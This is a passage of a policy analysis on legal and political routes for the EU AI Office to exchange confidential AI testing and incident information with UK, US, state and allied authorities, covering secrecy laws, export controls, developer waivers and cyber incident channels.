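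Financial regulators might also be able to get information from AI developers. The Treasury can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system, which allows the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to demand information from it. If the Treasury designated a developer of advanced AI models, these regulators would have powers over the developer and not only over the banks that use its products. Their interest would still be limited to financial stability and the resilience of financial services.

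**Company waivers** are the most practical way to start. UK AISI could offer a standard waiver whenever it agrees to test a model, letting the developer choose whether the AI Office receives the full results, a summary or nothing. Some developers would probably agree to share results, since the Code of Practice already expects them to pass on outside evaluators' reports where they can. But a developer facing a possible EU investigation, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in December 2026, would have good reason to refuse.

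Sharing **non-confidential material**, such as testing software and general warnings, needs no legal preparation and could begin immediately. This would be sensible whichever other route the governments chose.

The UK and the EU could combine waivers for test results with an arrangement that named both DSIT and Ofcom. The arrangement would be useful immediately for matters within Ofcom's remit, and would cover UK AISI more securely if Parliament later gave the institute powers.

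### How well could the UK keep the AI Office's secrets?

British law would provide much of the guarantee that Article 78(5) requires. UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. Section 3 makes it a crime for civil servants and government contractors to make a damaging disclosure of confidential information that the UK obtained from another state or an international organisation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

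The institute is also subject to the Freedom of Information Act, because it is part of a government department. The act has several exemptions that could protect shared information:

- Section 41 protects information that someone else gave the government in confidence. It is an absolute exemption, so the department does not have to weigh the public interest separately.
- Section 27 protects confidential information from other states and international organisations, including the EU. The department must weigh the public interest in disclosure.
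- Section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests, again subject to a public interest test.
- Sections 23 and 24 protect information from or about the intelligence agencies, and information that the government must withhold for national security.

A document from the AI Office would probably fall under both section 41 and section 27. UK AISI's own findings are less protected, because section 41 covers only information obtained from someone else, and a test result that the institute's staff produced may not qualify. The department would then have to rely mainly on the exemptions for commercial interests or national security. It could usually withhold detailed findings on how to attack a system, but might struggle to withhold an embarrassing score on an older model.

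Ofcom's refusal to release its own arrangement shows that British authorities are willing to use section 27 in dealings with the Commission. But the information commissioner and the courts can overrule such refusals, so the UK cannot promise absolute secrecy. Neither can the Commission, under its own access rules. Each side could promise to consult the other before releasing anything and to use every exemption that applies.

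UK AISI's promises to developers could be a greater obstacle than the law. Its testing agreements are not public, so it is unclear how many of them allow it to share findings with foreign governments. Anthropic evidently let UK AISI share its test results with the American institute in 2024, but it might not agree to share them with an EU enforcement authority. UK AISI would probably have to add a clause to each agreement.

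National security would also limit what the UK could share. If GCHQ helped with a test, the findings might reveal what British intelligence knows about foreign hackers. The government could send a classified version under the 2021 treaty, but only to people with the right clearance and a secure place to read it. If the findings contained American intelligence, the UK would normally need the US government's consent as well.

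### Would developers tell UK AISI less?

The main objection to sharing is that UK AISI could lose the access that makes its findings valuable. Suppose a developer lets the institute test an unreleased model without safeguards, and the institute finds that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If the institute passes this finding to the AI Office, it could lead to an investigation and then a fine. The developer might then submit its next model later, allow less time for testing, or keep the safeguards on. UK AISI could not compel it to do otherwise, and might not notice what it was missing.

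There is little direct evidence for or against this, because UK AISI and the AI Office are not known to exchange confidential information. Aviation offers a useful comparison. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, invited them to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many did not trust the FAA because it could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing the lessons, and the FAA does not use the reports to penalise pilots unless they involve accidents or crimes. The system still receives tens of thousands of reports a year.

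The aviation case supports the objection, since people were more willing to confide in a body that could not punish them. It also shows that such a body can pass useful information to a regulator without losing people's trust. However, NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots. UK AISI tests models from only a handful of companies, so specialists could often identify the developer from the findings alone.

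Developers' recent behaviour suggests that the risk is moderate. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards in autumn 2026, when the AI Office already had its enforcement powers and was asking the company formal questions. The office's powers alone have therefore not stopped OpenAI from working with UK AISI. But OpenAI might react differently if UK AISI automatically sent its full, unpublished findings to the AI Office.

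Wider circulation also increases the risk of leaks. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that sharing sensitive information with more people than necessary gives attackers more places to look for it. This matters most for instructions that could help someone defeat a model's safeguards. UK AISI could reduce the risk by letting a few AI Office staff read such material on its premises without taking copies. The AI Act uses a similar rule for documents on AI systems that police forces have developed.

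A use restriction would protect developers from a fine based on a preliminary test that the institute did not design as legal evidence. The AI Office could still use its own powers to look for the same problem.

Information could also flow only from the AI Office to UK AISI at first. Developers would have less to fear, because the institute cannot fine them and they have already given the information to an authority that can. The UK would learn of incidents early. However, Article 78(5) restricts transfers in this direction. UK AISI can send its findings to the AI Office with fewer legal difficulties, but developers are most likely to resent those transfers.

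The governments could avoid much of this problem by sharing test methods before results. UK AISI owns its unpublished tests and does not need a developer's permission to share them. With a good test of hacking ability, the AI Office could evaluate a model under Article 92 and obtain its own evidence without learning anything a developer had told the UK in confidence. The main risk is that a leaked test would lose its value, so UK AISI might begin with older tests whose loss would matter less.

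Sharing methods would also be easier to defend in Washington. The White House, which reportedly held up British access to new models in September 2026, might object if UK AISI passed findings on American models to a European regulator. It would have less reason to object to British scientists sharing questions they wrote themselves.

### The Oxford brief

In a March 2025 brief for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four levels of cooperation and consider which tasks suit each.

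| Level | Meaning | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Staff work together on a common problem | Low sensitivity, and neither body can solve the problem as well alone | Joint tests of released models |
| Coordination | Each body adapts its work to the other's | Low security risk and complementary skills | Agreeing who evaluates which systems |
| Communication | Each body informs the other without expecting it to act | Both benefit from the same evidence, and sensitivity is low | Sharing incidents reported at home |
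| Separation | Each body works alone | Sensitive information, limited resources or different priorities | Tests that need highly sensitive information |

The same subject can appear at several levels. On incidents, for example, the two bodies could build a common registry, align their definitions and tell each other about reports, but monitor highly sensitive cases separately. The brief also suggests paying for researchers to rotate between the two offices, and signing a memorandum of understanding as a first step towards making test results comparable. UK AISI could concentrate on developing new test methods and the AI Office on turning them into regulatory standards.

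The brief's approach is a sensible starting point because it treats "information sharing" as several decisions, but it is less useful for the hardest cases. Most forms of cooperation it describes depend on the information having low sensitivity, and its main answer for sensitive material is for the two bodies to work separately. It does not discuss Article 78(5) or explain how they could exchange secrets safely if they needed to.

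Several of the brief's assumptions are also out of date. At the time, the AI Office had not done any technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed one and tested models with its foreign partners. UK AISI had evaluated 16 models when the brief appeared, and about twice as many by the end of 2025. In the brief, shared incident reports were also meant to inform a "pending" British AI bill, which the government has still not introduced.

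The AI Office's new powers change the advice on dividing the work. In early 2025 it made sense for UK AISI to lead on the most advanced capabilities while the office built its staff. The office can now order its own evaluations and may have to defend the results in court. It could use British methods, but would be unwise to base a fine on a test it could not repeat.

The events of 2026 have also weakened the case for keeping highly sensitive incidents separate. The brief gives cybersecurity incidents at AI companies as its example. The Hugging Face break-in was one, and other governments had good reason to want to know about it quickly. A full technical account might still be too dangerous to circulate, but the AI Office and UK AISI could agree to exchange a short warning within a day or two, stating the type of target, the date and the weakness the agent used. They could withhold the developer's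 name unless the recipient needed it to protect its own systems.

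## What would it take for the EU and the US to share confidential information on AI?

The AI Office could send American agencies a general warning today, but exchanging developers' secrets with the US would be harder than with the UK. CAISI is not a regulator, and no known law lets it send those secrets abroad without the developer's consent. The White House also manages early access to the most capable models under rules it has not published. Cyber incidents are the most promising start, because both sides want help with them and a useful warning need not contain many secrets.

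### Does CAISI meet the tests of Article 78(5)?

CAISI cannot compel developers to do anything, so on the narrow reading it is not a "regulatory authority". As with UK AISI, one could argue that it shares the status of its parent department, which for CAISI is the Commerce Department. The argument is stronger for CAISI because the Commerce Department has used legal powers over AI models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls, and in June 2026 the department applied them to two Anthropic models.

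However, BIS and NIST are separate parts of the department, and export controls govern who may receive a model, not how well its developer manages risks. Naming BIS in an arrangement would help with the legal test but create a practical problem. If the AI Office sent the department a passage from a model report showing that a model's safeguards were easy to get around, the department might restrict exports of the model. Europeans would then lose access because their own regulator had shared the evidence. The Commission would therefore want to bar the department from using the information for export controls, but American officials would find it hard to promise to ignore a national security risk after reading about it.

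The necessity test would be easier to pass. The AI Office has few weapons experts, so it could justify asking CAISI for help with a chapter on biological weapons. Trade agreements are unlikely to prevent sharing, since the EU and the US have no comprehensive one.

The Commission would also have to judge whether the US could guarantee adequate confidentiality. Evaluators from across the government take part in CAISI's work, so a shared document could reach the military and the intelligence agencies unless the arrangement prevented it. The center's unsettled leadership makes it less clear who would keep its promises, and also affects the value of what the AI Office would receive in return. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that critics feared the center could soften its findings to suit the tech industry.

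CAISI probably could not conclude an arrangement alone. The State Department normally has to authorise a binding agreement, and since 2023 the government has had to report significant non-binding ones to Congress.

### CAISI's agreements with companies

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. It signed memorandums of understanding (MOUs) with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that those two agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

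The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. According to NIST, they also support information sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities and international competition. "Information sharing" probably means sharing between the companies and American agencies.

The texts of the agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they allow CAISI to pass findings to foreign governments. The 2024 announcement mentioned the British institute as a partner, but the May 2026 one mentions no foreign partner. CAISI may still have permission to share with the British institute, but the AI Office has no reason to assume that any such permission extends to the EU. The AI Office could ask the developers that signed the agreements what the terms allow.

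### What does US secrecy law protect?

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for US federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorises them to. Offenders can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and dismissed. The act would help protect developers' secrets that the AI Office sent to CAISI.

The Trade Secrets Act would also hinder transfers from the US to the EU. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation can authorise disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to make such a rule. The FDA can send trade secrets to foreign regulators because a statute allows it. CAISI has no known equivalent, so it would need the developer's consent or a new law. The restriction might also apply to CAISI's own test results, because the act covers what officials learn about a company by examining it.

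The Freedom of Information Act lets people request US government documents, but its fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". Courts have accepted that a foreign government body can count as a person. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It would therefore help for the AI Office to mark its documents as confidential and, before sending them, get a written assurance from the US that they will be kept private.

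The exemption gives less protection to results that CAISI produces itself, because CAISI did not obtain them from anyone else. A separate law can protect research results for up to five years if an agency produced them under a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that NIST often uses. It is not publicly known whether CAISI's agreements with developers are of this type.

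The US government could also classify what the AI Office sent. The 2009 executive order on classification presumes that leaking information a foreign government gave in confidence would damage national security. Classification would keep the information from journalists, but also from any CAISI evaluator without a security clearance. If the AI Office wanted a technical opinion from CAISI's scientists, they might be unable to give one.

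None of these laws would reliably keep a document from Congress. The House Judiciary Committee has subpoenaed technology companies for their communications with EU digital regulators, and in 2025 it published some of the material. It could also demand the AI Office's correspondence with CAISI. The Commission could ask for notice of any such demand, like the notice the FDA gets from its European partners, but no American agency could promise that Congress would keep the documents confidential.

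The US could share classified findings with the EU under a 2007 agreement on protecting classified information. The agreement governs how each side handles the information it receives, but does not entitle either side to receive any.

### The order and the export controls of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Mythos raised concerns about AI's hacking abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide this based on a classified test of hacking ability. The developer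 could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together.

The order does not name CAISI, but the three lead agencies must consult the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST. CAISI may therefore advise on the framework but does not run it, so an arrangement with CAISI alone might leave out the agencies that know most about a model's hacking abilities.

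The wording also helps explain why the White House asked developers in September to hold new models back from UK AISI. Under the order, if a foreign institute counts as a trusted partner, it would receive a covered model after the US government does. This sequence is voluntary, however, and the order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. Just Security, an American law and policy site, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a licence without an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

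Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power. It told Anthropic that exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person required a licence, even if that person was in the US (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the directive came three days after Fable 5's launch and cited concerns about "emerging and foundational technologies". Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and began restoring them on 30 June.

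The legal theory behind the directive can be disputed, because someone who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it. BIS had advised cloud companies for years that letting foreign customers use computers in the US was generally not an export. But a developer that depends on the department's goodwill may comply and negotiate rather than go to court.

After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with the government. The government approved a wider launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that these steps together amount to licensing. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of legal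 limits.

A developer that needs the US government's approval to release a product has a reason to ask the government before showing the product to the EU, whether or not "licensing" is the right word for that approval.

EU leaders responded by asking for cooperation. Virkkunen said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). On 17 June the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a G7 meeting in Evian that the two sides "need to be strong partners in AI". She argued that Europeans and Americans use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). More than 100 American and allied cyber experts also called for an end to the restrictions, the German Marshall Fund reports.

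### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August and showed it to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Others have had to rely on leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Even the companies involved were largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

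The secrecy makes it hard for the AI Office to plan an arrangement. Under the order, government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, permitted use and nondisclosure. These presumably stop American officials from leaking developers' secrets. They might also stop officials from telling a foreign authority what they found, or stop developers from disclosing the government's findings. The AI Office cannot tell whether the conditions do either, and developers who know may not be allowed to say.

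It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. When Axios raised the question in August in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The reported reversal on UK AISI suggests that the framework contains no absolute ban, or that the White House can make exceptions, but in either case it is unclear how the EU would be treated.

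Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued four federal agencies for details of the AI testing framework, including how they choose companies and what legal authority they rely on, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding the details. In the meantime, the Commission could ask for a confidential briefing on only the part it needs, the rules on what agencies and developers may tell foreign authorities.

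### Could the US control the export of a test result?

A model's test score on its own is probably not subject to export controls. The Commerce Department's rules cover "technology", which roughly means unpublished information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Learning that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks does not help anyone build the model. Even if the model needs an export licence, a report about it does not automatically need one.

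The evidence behind the score may be harder to share than the score itself, because US arms-export rules could cover it. Just Security notes that the most advanced models can probably generate technical information covered by those rules, such as code for a missile guidance system. If a tester got a model to write such code, the rules could also apply to the transcript. The AI Office might then receive the finding that a model can design missile components but not the transcript that proves it.

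Hacking is a special case because the US controls technology for developing some kinds of intrusion software, but exempts reports of a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. A developer could therefore report a flaw in European software to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so that ENISA could help get it fixed. The exemption would be less certain to apply if the developer sent the same report to the AI Office as evidence about the model, because the office supervises developers and does not repair software.

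Export law would mainly restrict the companies, because the rules contain exceptions for transfers by the US government. If the White House wanted CAISI to share a result, officials could usually find a lawful way. A developer that had signed a waiver might still need a licence to share the most technical parts of a report. An arrangement could make this easier if BIS agreed in advance which findings needed no licence.

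### Why the politics are difficult

The Trump administration sees EU digital rules as a burden on American companies. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* recounts that the administration has threatened tariffs over these rules and restricted travel by some researchers and policymakers. It understandably objects to sharing information. If CAISI gave the AI Office a finding that led to a fine of 3% of an American company's worldwide turnover, the administration would have helped a foreign government punish a company that had cooperated voluntarily. Other developers might then show CAISI less, and the same concern arises with UK AISI.

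The administration opposes international AI regulation, but it could still accept a confidentiality arrangement, because this creates no new duties for developers. However, American officials may suspect that technical cooperation with the EU will gradually commit them to European definitions of risk.

The Commission will not give up enforcement in exchange for information. In her annual address to the European Parliament, von der Leyen said, "We set our own standards, we set our own regulations." In October Virkkunen said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, according to Uuk. The Commission could not fairly promise OpenAI or Anthropic lenient treatment in return for American test results, because it must apply the same law to their European and Chinese competitors.

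In November, EU countries resisted a US plan to turn Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains, into a broader economic security pact. They objected to vague definitions and risks to their regulatory autonomy, and the US preference for the word "superintelligence" also caused disagreement, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). An arrangement limited to confidentiality would avoid most of these problems, especially if it used neutral terms such as "model" and "incident".

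The midterm elections may help a little. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A friendlier Congress could hold hearings and pass spending bills, but it could not make the agencies share information, because the president will control CAISI, the NSA and the Commerce Department until January 2029.

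The interests of the EU and the US are closest on cybersecurity. The same software runs on both sides of the Atlantic, so an attack that works against a German hospital will often work against an American one. The German Marshall Fund observes that trust between European and American cyber specialists survived the events of June because of years of joint operations and intelligence sharing.

### The cybersecurity recognition talks

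The EU and the US committed in their 2025 trade framework to pursue a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. Under such agreements, each side normally accepts the other's tests or certificates, so manufacturers do not have to prove the same thing twice. This one would probably cover the security of connected products and software, not what an AI model can do.

Relying on each other's assessments could lead the EU and the US to share confidential information on AI. In medicines, they agreed to rely on each other's factory inspections, then found they needed each other's full reports. If European officials had to rely on an American assessment of a product's security, they would have a similar reason to ask for the evidence. But medicine regulators inspected factories under comparable laws, whereas the EU and the US have not agreed on what a safe AI model is.

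The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, built around the recognition agreement. The group would mainly settle disputes over export controls before they cut off users again. European officials had no agreed place to question the June decision, and the group could provide one. It would also bring in BIS and the White House, which have more influence than CAISI over access. However, trade officials in the group might try to bargain over AI Act fines, so the Commission would be wise to keep enforcement cases off its agenda.

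The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recommends that Europeans avoid the label "AI safety", which has become politically contentious in Washington, and talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead. This is sound tactical advice, and the Commission would lose little by following it, but a new label would not change CAISI's legal status or give it permission to release a company's secrets.

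### Comparing the routes

The times below are rough estimates and assume that neither government blocks the route for political reasons.

| Route | What it could cover | What it needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber channel | Warnings about attacks, vulnerabilities and escaped agents | Contact points and rules for handling warnings | 3 to 9 months |
| Company waivers | Test results and parts of model reports | A developer's consent, and an export licence for some details | Weeks to months |
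| A federal regulator | Incident reports and safety documents | An act of Congress, then a confidentiality arrangement | 2 years or more |
| State authorities | Incident reports and risk summaries | An arrangement with a state, and probably changes to its law | 1 to 2 years, or longer if the federal government sues |

### A channel for cyber incidents

A cyber channel would be a better start than another general dialogue like the one in 2024, which dealt partly with weather modelling. It could build on the working arrangement that ENISA and CISA signed in December 2023 to exchange knowledge and best practices. The AI Office would need to join because it, rather than ENISA, receives the incident reports from AI developers.

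CISA also has a better claim than CAISI to be a regulatory authority. A 2022 law allows it to make incident-reporting rules for operators of critical infrastructure and to subpoena operators that fail to report. Those powers cover power stations and hospitals more clearly than AI developers, so the Commission would have to accept that regulating the organisations harmed by an incident is enough. Article 78(5) does not require the foreign authority to regulate the company whose secrets it receives.

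The two sides could start by exchanging only warnings that contain no confidential information. If an AI agent broke into a European hospital's records, the AI Office could tell CISA what kind of system the agent had attacked and which weakness it had used, once any patch was available. Before then, the warning would be far more sensitive, and the office would need a confidentiality arrangement or the software owner's permission to share it.

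The June order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse could be another contact for the EU, since European operators use much of the same software. It could send fixes to ENISA and American operators at the same time, without revealing which AI model had found the flaws.

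The US may also soon have more to exchange. On 9 October, according to The Straits Times, the president's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. No known statute makes this a general duty, and it is unclear which agency would receive the reports. If one agency did collect them, the AI Office and the US would for the first time hold similar information about the same companies. They could then check whether a developer had told both governments the same thing, although companies under EU investigation would strongly oppose this.

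The channel's main weakness is that CISA may not know enough, because it lacked early access to the original Mythos model and the NSA controls the classified assessments.

### Company waivers

Waivers from developers would avoid the question of CAISI's status and the main restriction in the Trade Secrets Act. A developer could let CAISI send the AI Office a finding, let the AI Office send CAISI part of a model report, or send the document directly.

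American developers could exclude transcripts that might need an export licence. But they would probably consult the White House first, which might object even if the law allowed the transfer. In September, the White House reportedly held back models from the UK, a close intelligence ally. It has more reason to worry about the EU, which, unlike the UK, can fine American developers.

A waiver could begin with models that are already on the market and have completed American testing. The White House said it delayed the British because US systems had to be secure first, and that reason would apply less to these models. The AI Office would learn about risks later than UK AISI does, but still in time to demand changes from a developer.

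### A federal regulator

Congress could solve the status problem by giving an agency the power to demand information from AI developers. For sharing to work, the law would also need a clause like the FDA's that lets the agency send trade secrets to foreign authorities.

No bill that would clearly do all this is close to passing. The bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would give CAISI a legal basis but leave its work largely unchanged. The Center for American Progress mentions two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with dangerous models and limits on the president's control over them. Giving an agency the power to stop a model would make the agency a regulator, but would not by itself authorise it to send documents to Brussels. All three bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them first, so their sponsors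 will probably have to reintroduce them.

OpenAI has proposed a different approach, in which Congress would write the main state laws on advanced models into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank. OpenAI would benefit from one set of rules instead of several. The EU might benefit too, if Congress directed the incident reports that those laws require to CAISI. CAISI would then receive information by law, so the Commission could more easily treat it as a regulatory authority.

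Under the US SAFE WEB Act, the Federal Trade Commission can already send confidential information to foreign law enforcement agencies that promise to protect it, mainly in cases of fraud and deception. The AI Office could use this route if a developer had lied to consumers about a model's safety, but not if the concern were that a model could attack power grids. The act expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

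### California and New York

Some states already collect information that CAISI does not. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The AI Office would value those summaries because developers dispute its right to ask about models they have not yet put on the market.

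New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is very similar. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The department fits the term "regulatory authority" better than any federal body that tests AI models. The German Marshall Fund suggests both states' agencies as partners for the AI Office.

Article 78(5) refers to regulatory authorities "of third countries", and an agency of a US state arguably qualifies. There is a precedent in insurance, where states supervise most American insurers. A 2017 agreement between the EU and the US encourages supervisors on both sides to exchange confidential information and includes model terms for doing so. But the federal government negotiated that agreement and accepted the states' role.

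California's law is a more immediate obstacle. It exempts incident reports from public records requests and lets officials share them with the federal government, the governor, the legislature and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign authorities. The legislature would probably have to add them before the state could share a confidential report with the AI Office.

The US Constitution also forbids states from making agreements with a foreign power without the consent of Congress. The Supreme Court has read this narrowly, to cover mainly agreements that increase a state's power at the federal government's expense. In 2020 a federal court in California upheld the state's agreement with Québec to link their carbon markets, after the first Trump administration challenged it. A non-binding text on confidentiality would be more modest than that agreement.

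A separate doctrine prevents states from interfering with the president's foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with the president's agreements with European governments. The administration could argue that California was undermining federal policy by helping the EU enforce the AI Act against American companies. California could reply that it was only exchanging safety information, and that no treaty or statute forbade this. It would have a reasonable case, but the information might no longer be useful by the time the lawsuit ended.

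The administration is already trying to weaken state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order of 11 December 2025, set out a national policy against burdensome state rules. It also created a task force to sue states, partly on the ground that compelled reporting violates developers' freedom of speech. The German Marshall Fund notes that many lawyers doubt an order can override state law without Congress. But Congress could override it, and if California then stopped receiving the reports, an arrangement with the state would lose most of its value.

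US state officials and European officials can exchange public information with much less legal risk than confidential information. The German Marshall Fund proposes a regular dialogue between European and state legislators, with a shared collection of audit reports and results from attempts to make models misbehave. From 2027, California must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, which the AI Office can read without a sharing arrangement.

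## Can sharing be extended from pairs of countries to a group of allies?

A group of allies could fairly soon exchange warnings about AI incidents under a single agreement. Sharing developers' secrets would be harder, because each new member adds another place they could leak from. In 2026 most practical agreements were still between two countries. In the declarations they signed that autumn, leaders promised to share alerts but set out no procedure for sending them.

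### The arithmetic

If every pair of authorities makes its own arrangement, a group of n authorities needs n(n − 1)/2 arrangements. That is 10 arrangements for five authorities and 45 for ten, whereas a common arrangement for ten authorities needs only ten signatures. An eleventh member would have to make ten more two-party arrangements, or add one signature to the common arrangement.

Article 78(5) allows both bilateral and multilateral arrangements. A multilateral arrangement would replace fewer bilateral ones for the AI Office than the formula suggests, because the office needs arrangements only with its own partners. If the ten were the members of the existing network of institutes, the office would need eight bilateral arrangements, since the AI Act already governs its exchanges with France. The 36 pairs that do not include the EU would need arrangements only if those members also wanted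 to exchange secrets with each other.

A common arrangement also has drawbacks. All ten members must agree on every clause and every later change. Each recipient outside the EU must still be a regulatory authority, so a common text would not resolve the doubts about whether UK AISI and CAISI qualify. The Commission would also have more reason to seek the Council's endorsement, because a pact with eight governments would be hard to present as routine administration.

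### The UK's agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway

The UK made or renewed three agreements on AI security in 2026. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Australia on 25 May, as DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) announced. Australia was still setting up its institute then, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). On 13 October the UK and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership, as described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 12 November.

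| | Australia | Canada | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Capabilities, risks, research findings and testing practice | Capabilities, risks and testing practice, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting | Capabilities, risks and testing practice, including on cybersecurity |
| Staff exchanges | Possible | To be explored | Not mentioned |
| Joint testing | Joint research on test methods | "Coordinated evaluation activities" to be explored | Not mentioned for frontier models |
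| Binding? | Probably not | Not stated, but probably not | No |

Only the Norwegian text expressly rules out legal rights and obligations. The Australian memorandum is probably non-binding because British memorandums usually are, and the Canadian announcement consists mostly of plans to explore or enhance something. None of the three commits the partners to testing a model together, whereas the UK's 2024 memorandum with the US envisaged at least one joint test.

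The Canadian agreement is the only one that deals with sensitive information. It relies on the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The EU is not a member. If a Canadian agency sent UK AISI a report through a Five Eyes channel, the institute would normally need Canada's consent before forwarding it to the EU. The UK therefore cannot freely relay information between its partners, even though it now has agreements with four of them.

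The Norwegian statement, which is public in full, has no rules on storing shared information or using it for other purposes. The public accounts of the Australian and Canadian agreements mention none. All three would need a confidentiality annex before they could serve as models for Article 78(5).

They would also need a clause on successor bodies. DSIT announced the Australian agreement in May, but the Norwegian statement names a different British ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as coordinator. A group of ten would have to deal with such changes regularly.

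### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the UN General Assembly, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to submit models to mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They do not define such incidents or name anyone to receive the reports.

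The initiative's text calls for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models reach certain levels of capability. This wording is more cautious than press descriptions of the initiative as a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety.

Leaders from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, for the Commission, signed the call at its launch. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries had signed by the next day. Perspektif's Turkish-language article *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 by 25 September, still without the US and China. The UK, France, Japan and South Korea were not among the first signatories.

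The US is unlikely to join such a group soon. Uuk cites a Politico report that President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Uuk also reports that Canada has proposed a "Technology Stability Board" and that November's open letter to EU leaders calls for the EU to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and makes recommendations that are not legally binding.

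The information such an institution would need depends on its task. It could set standards mostly from published methods, but to verify a developer's claims it would need safety documents and perhaps access to the model. The AI Office could not easily provide the documents, because Article 78(5) covers regulatory authorities "of third countries" and does not mention international organisations. The EU would probably need either the developer's consent or another legal basis, such as an international agreement.

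### The Paris Call

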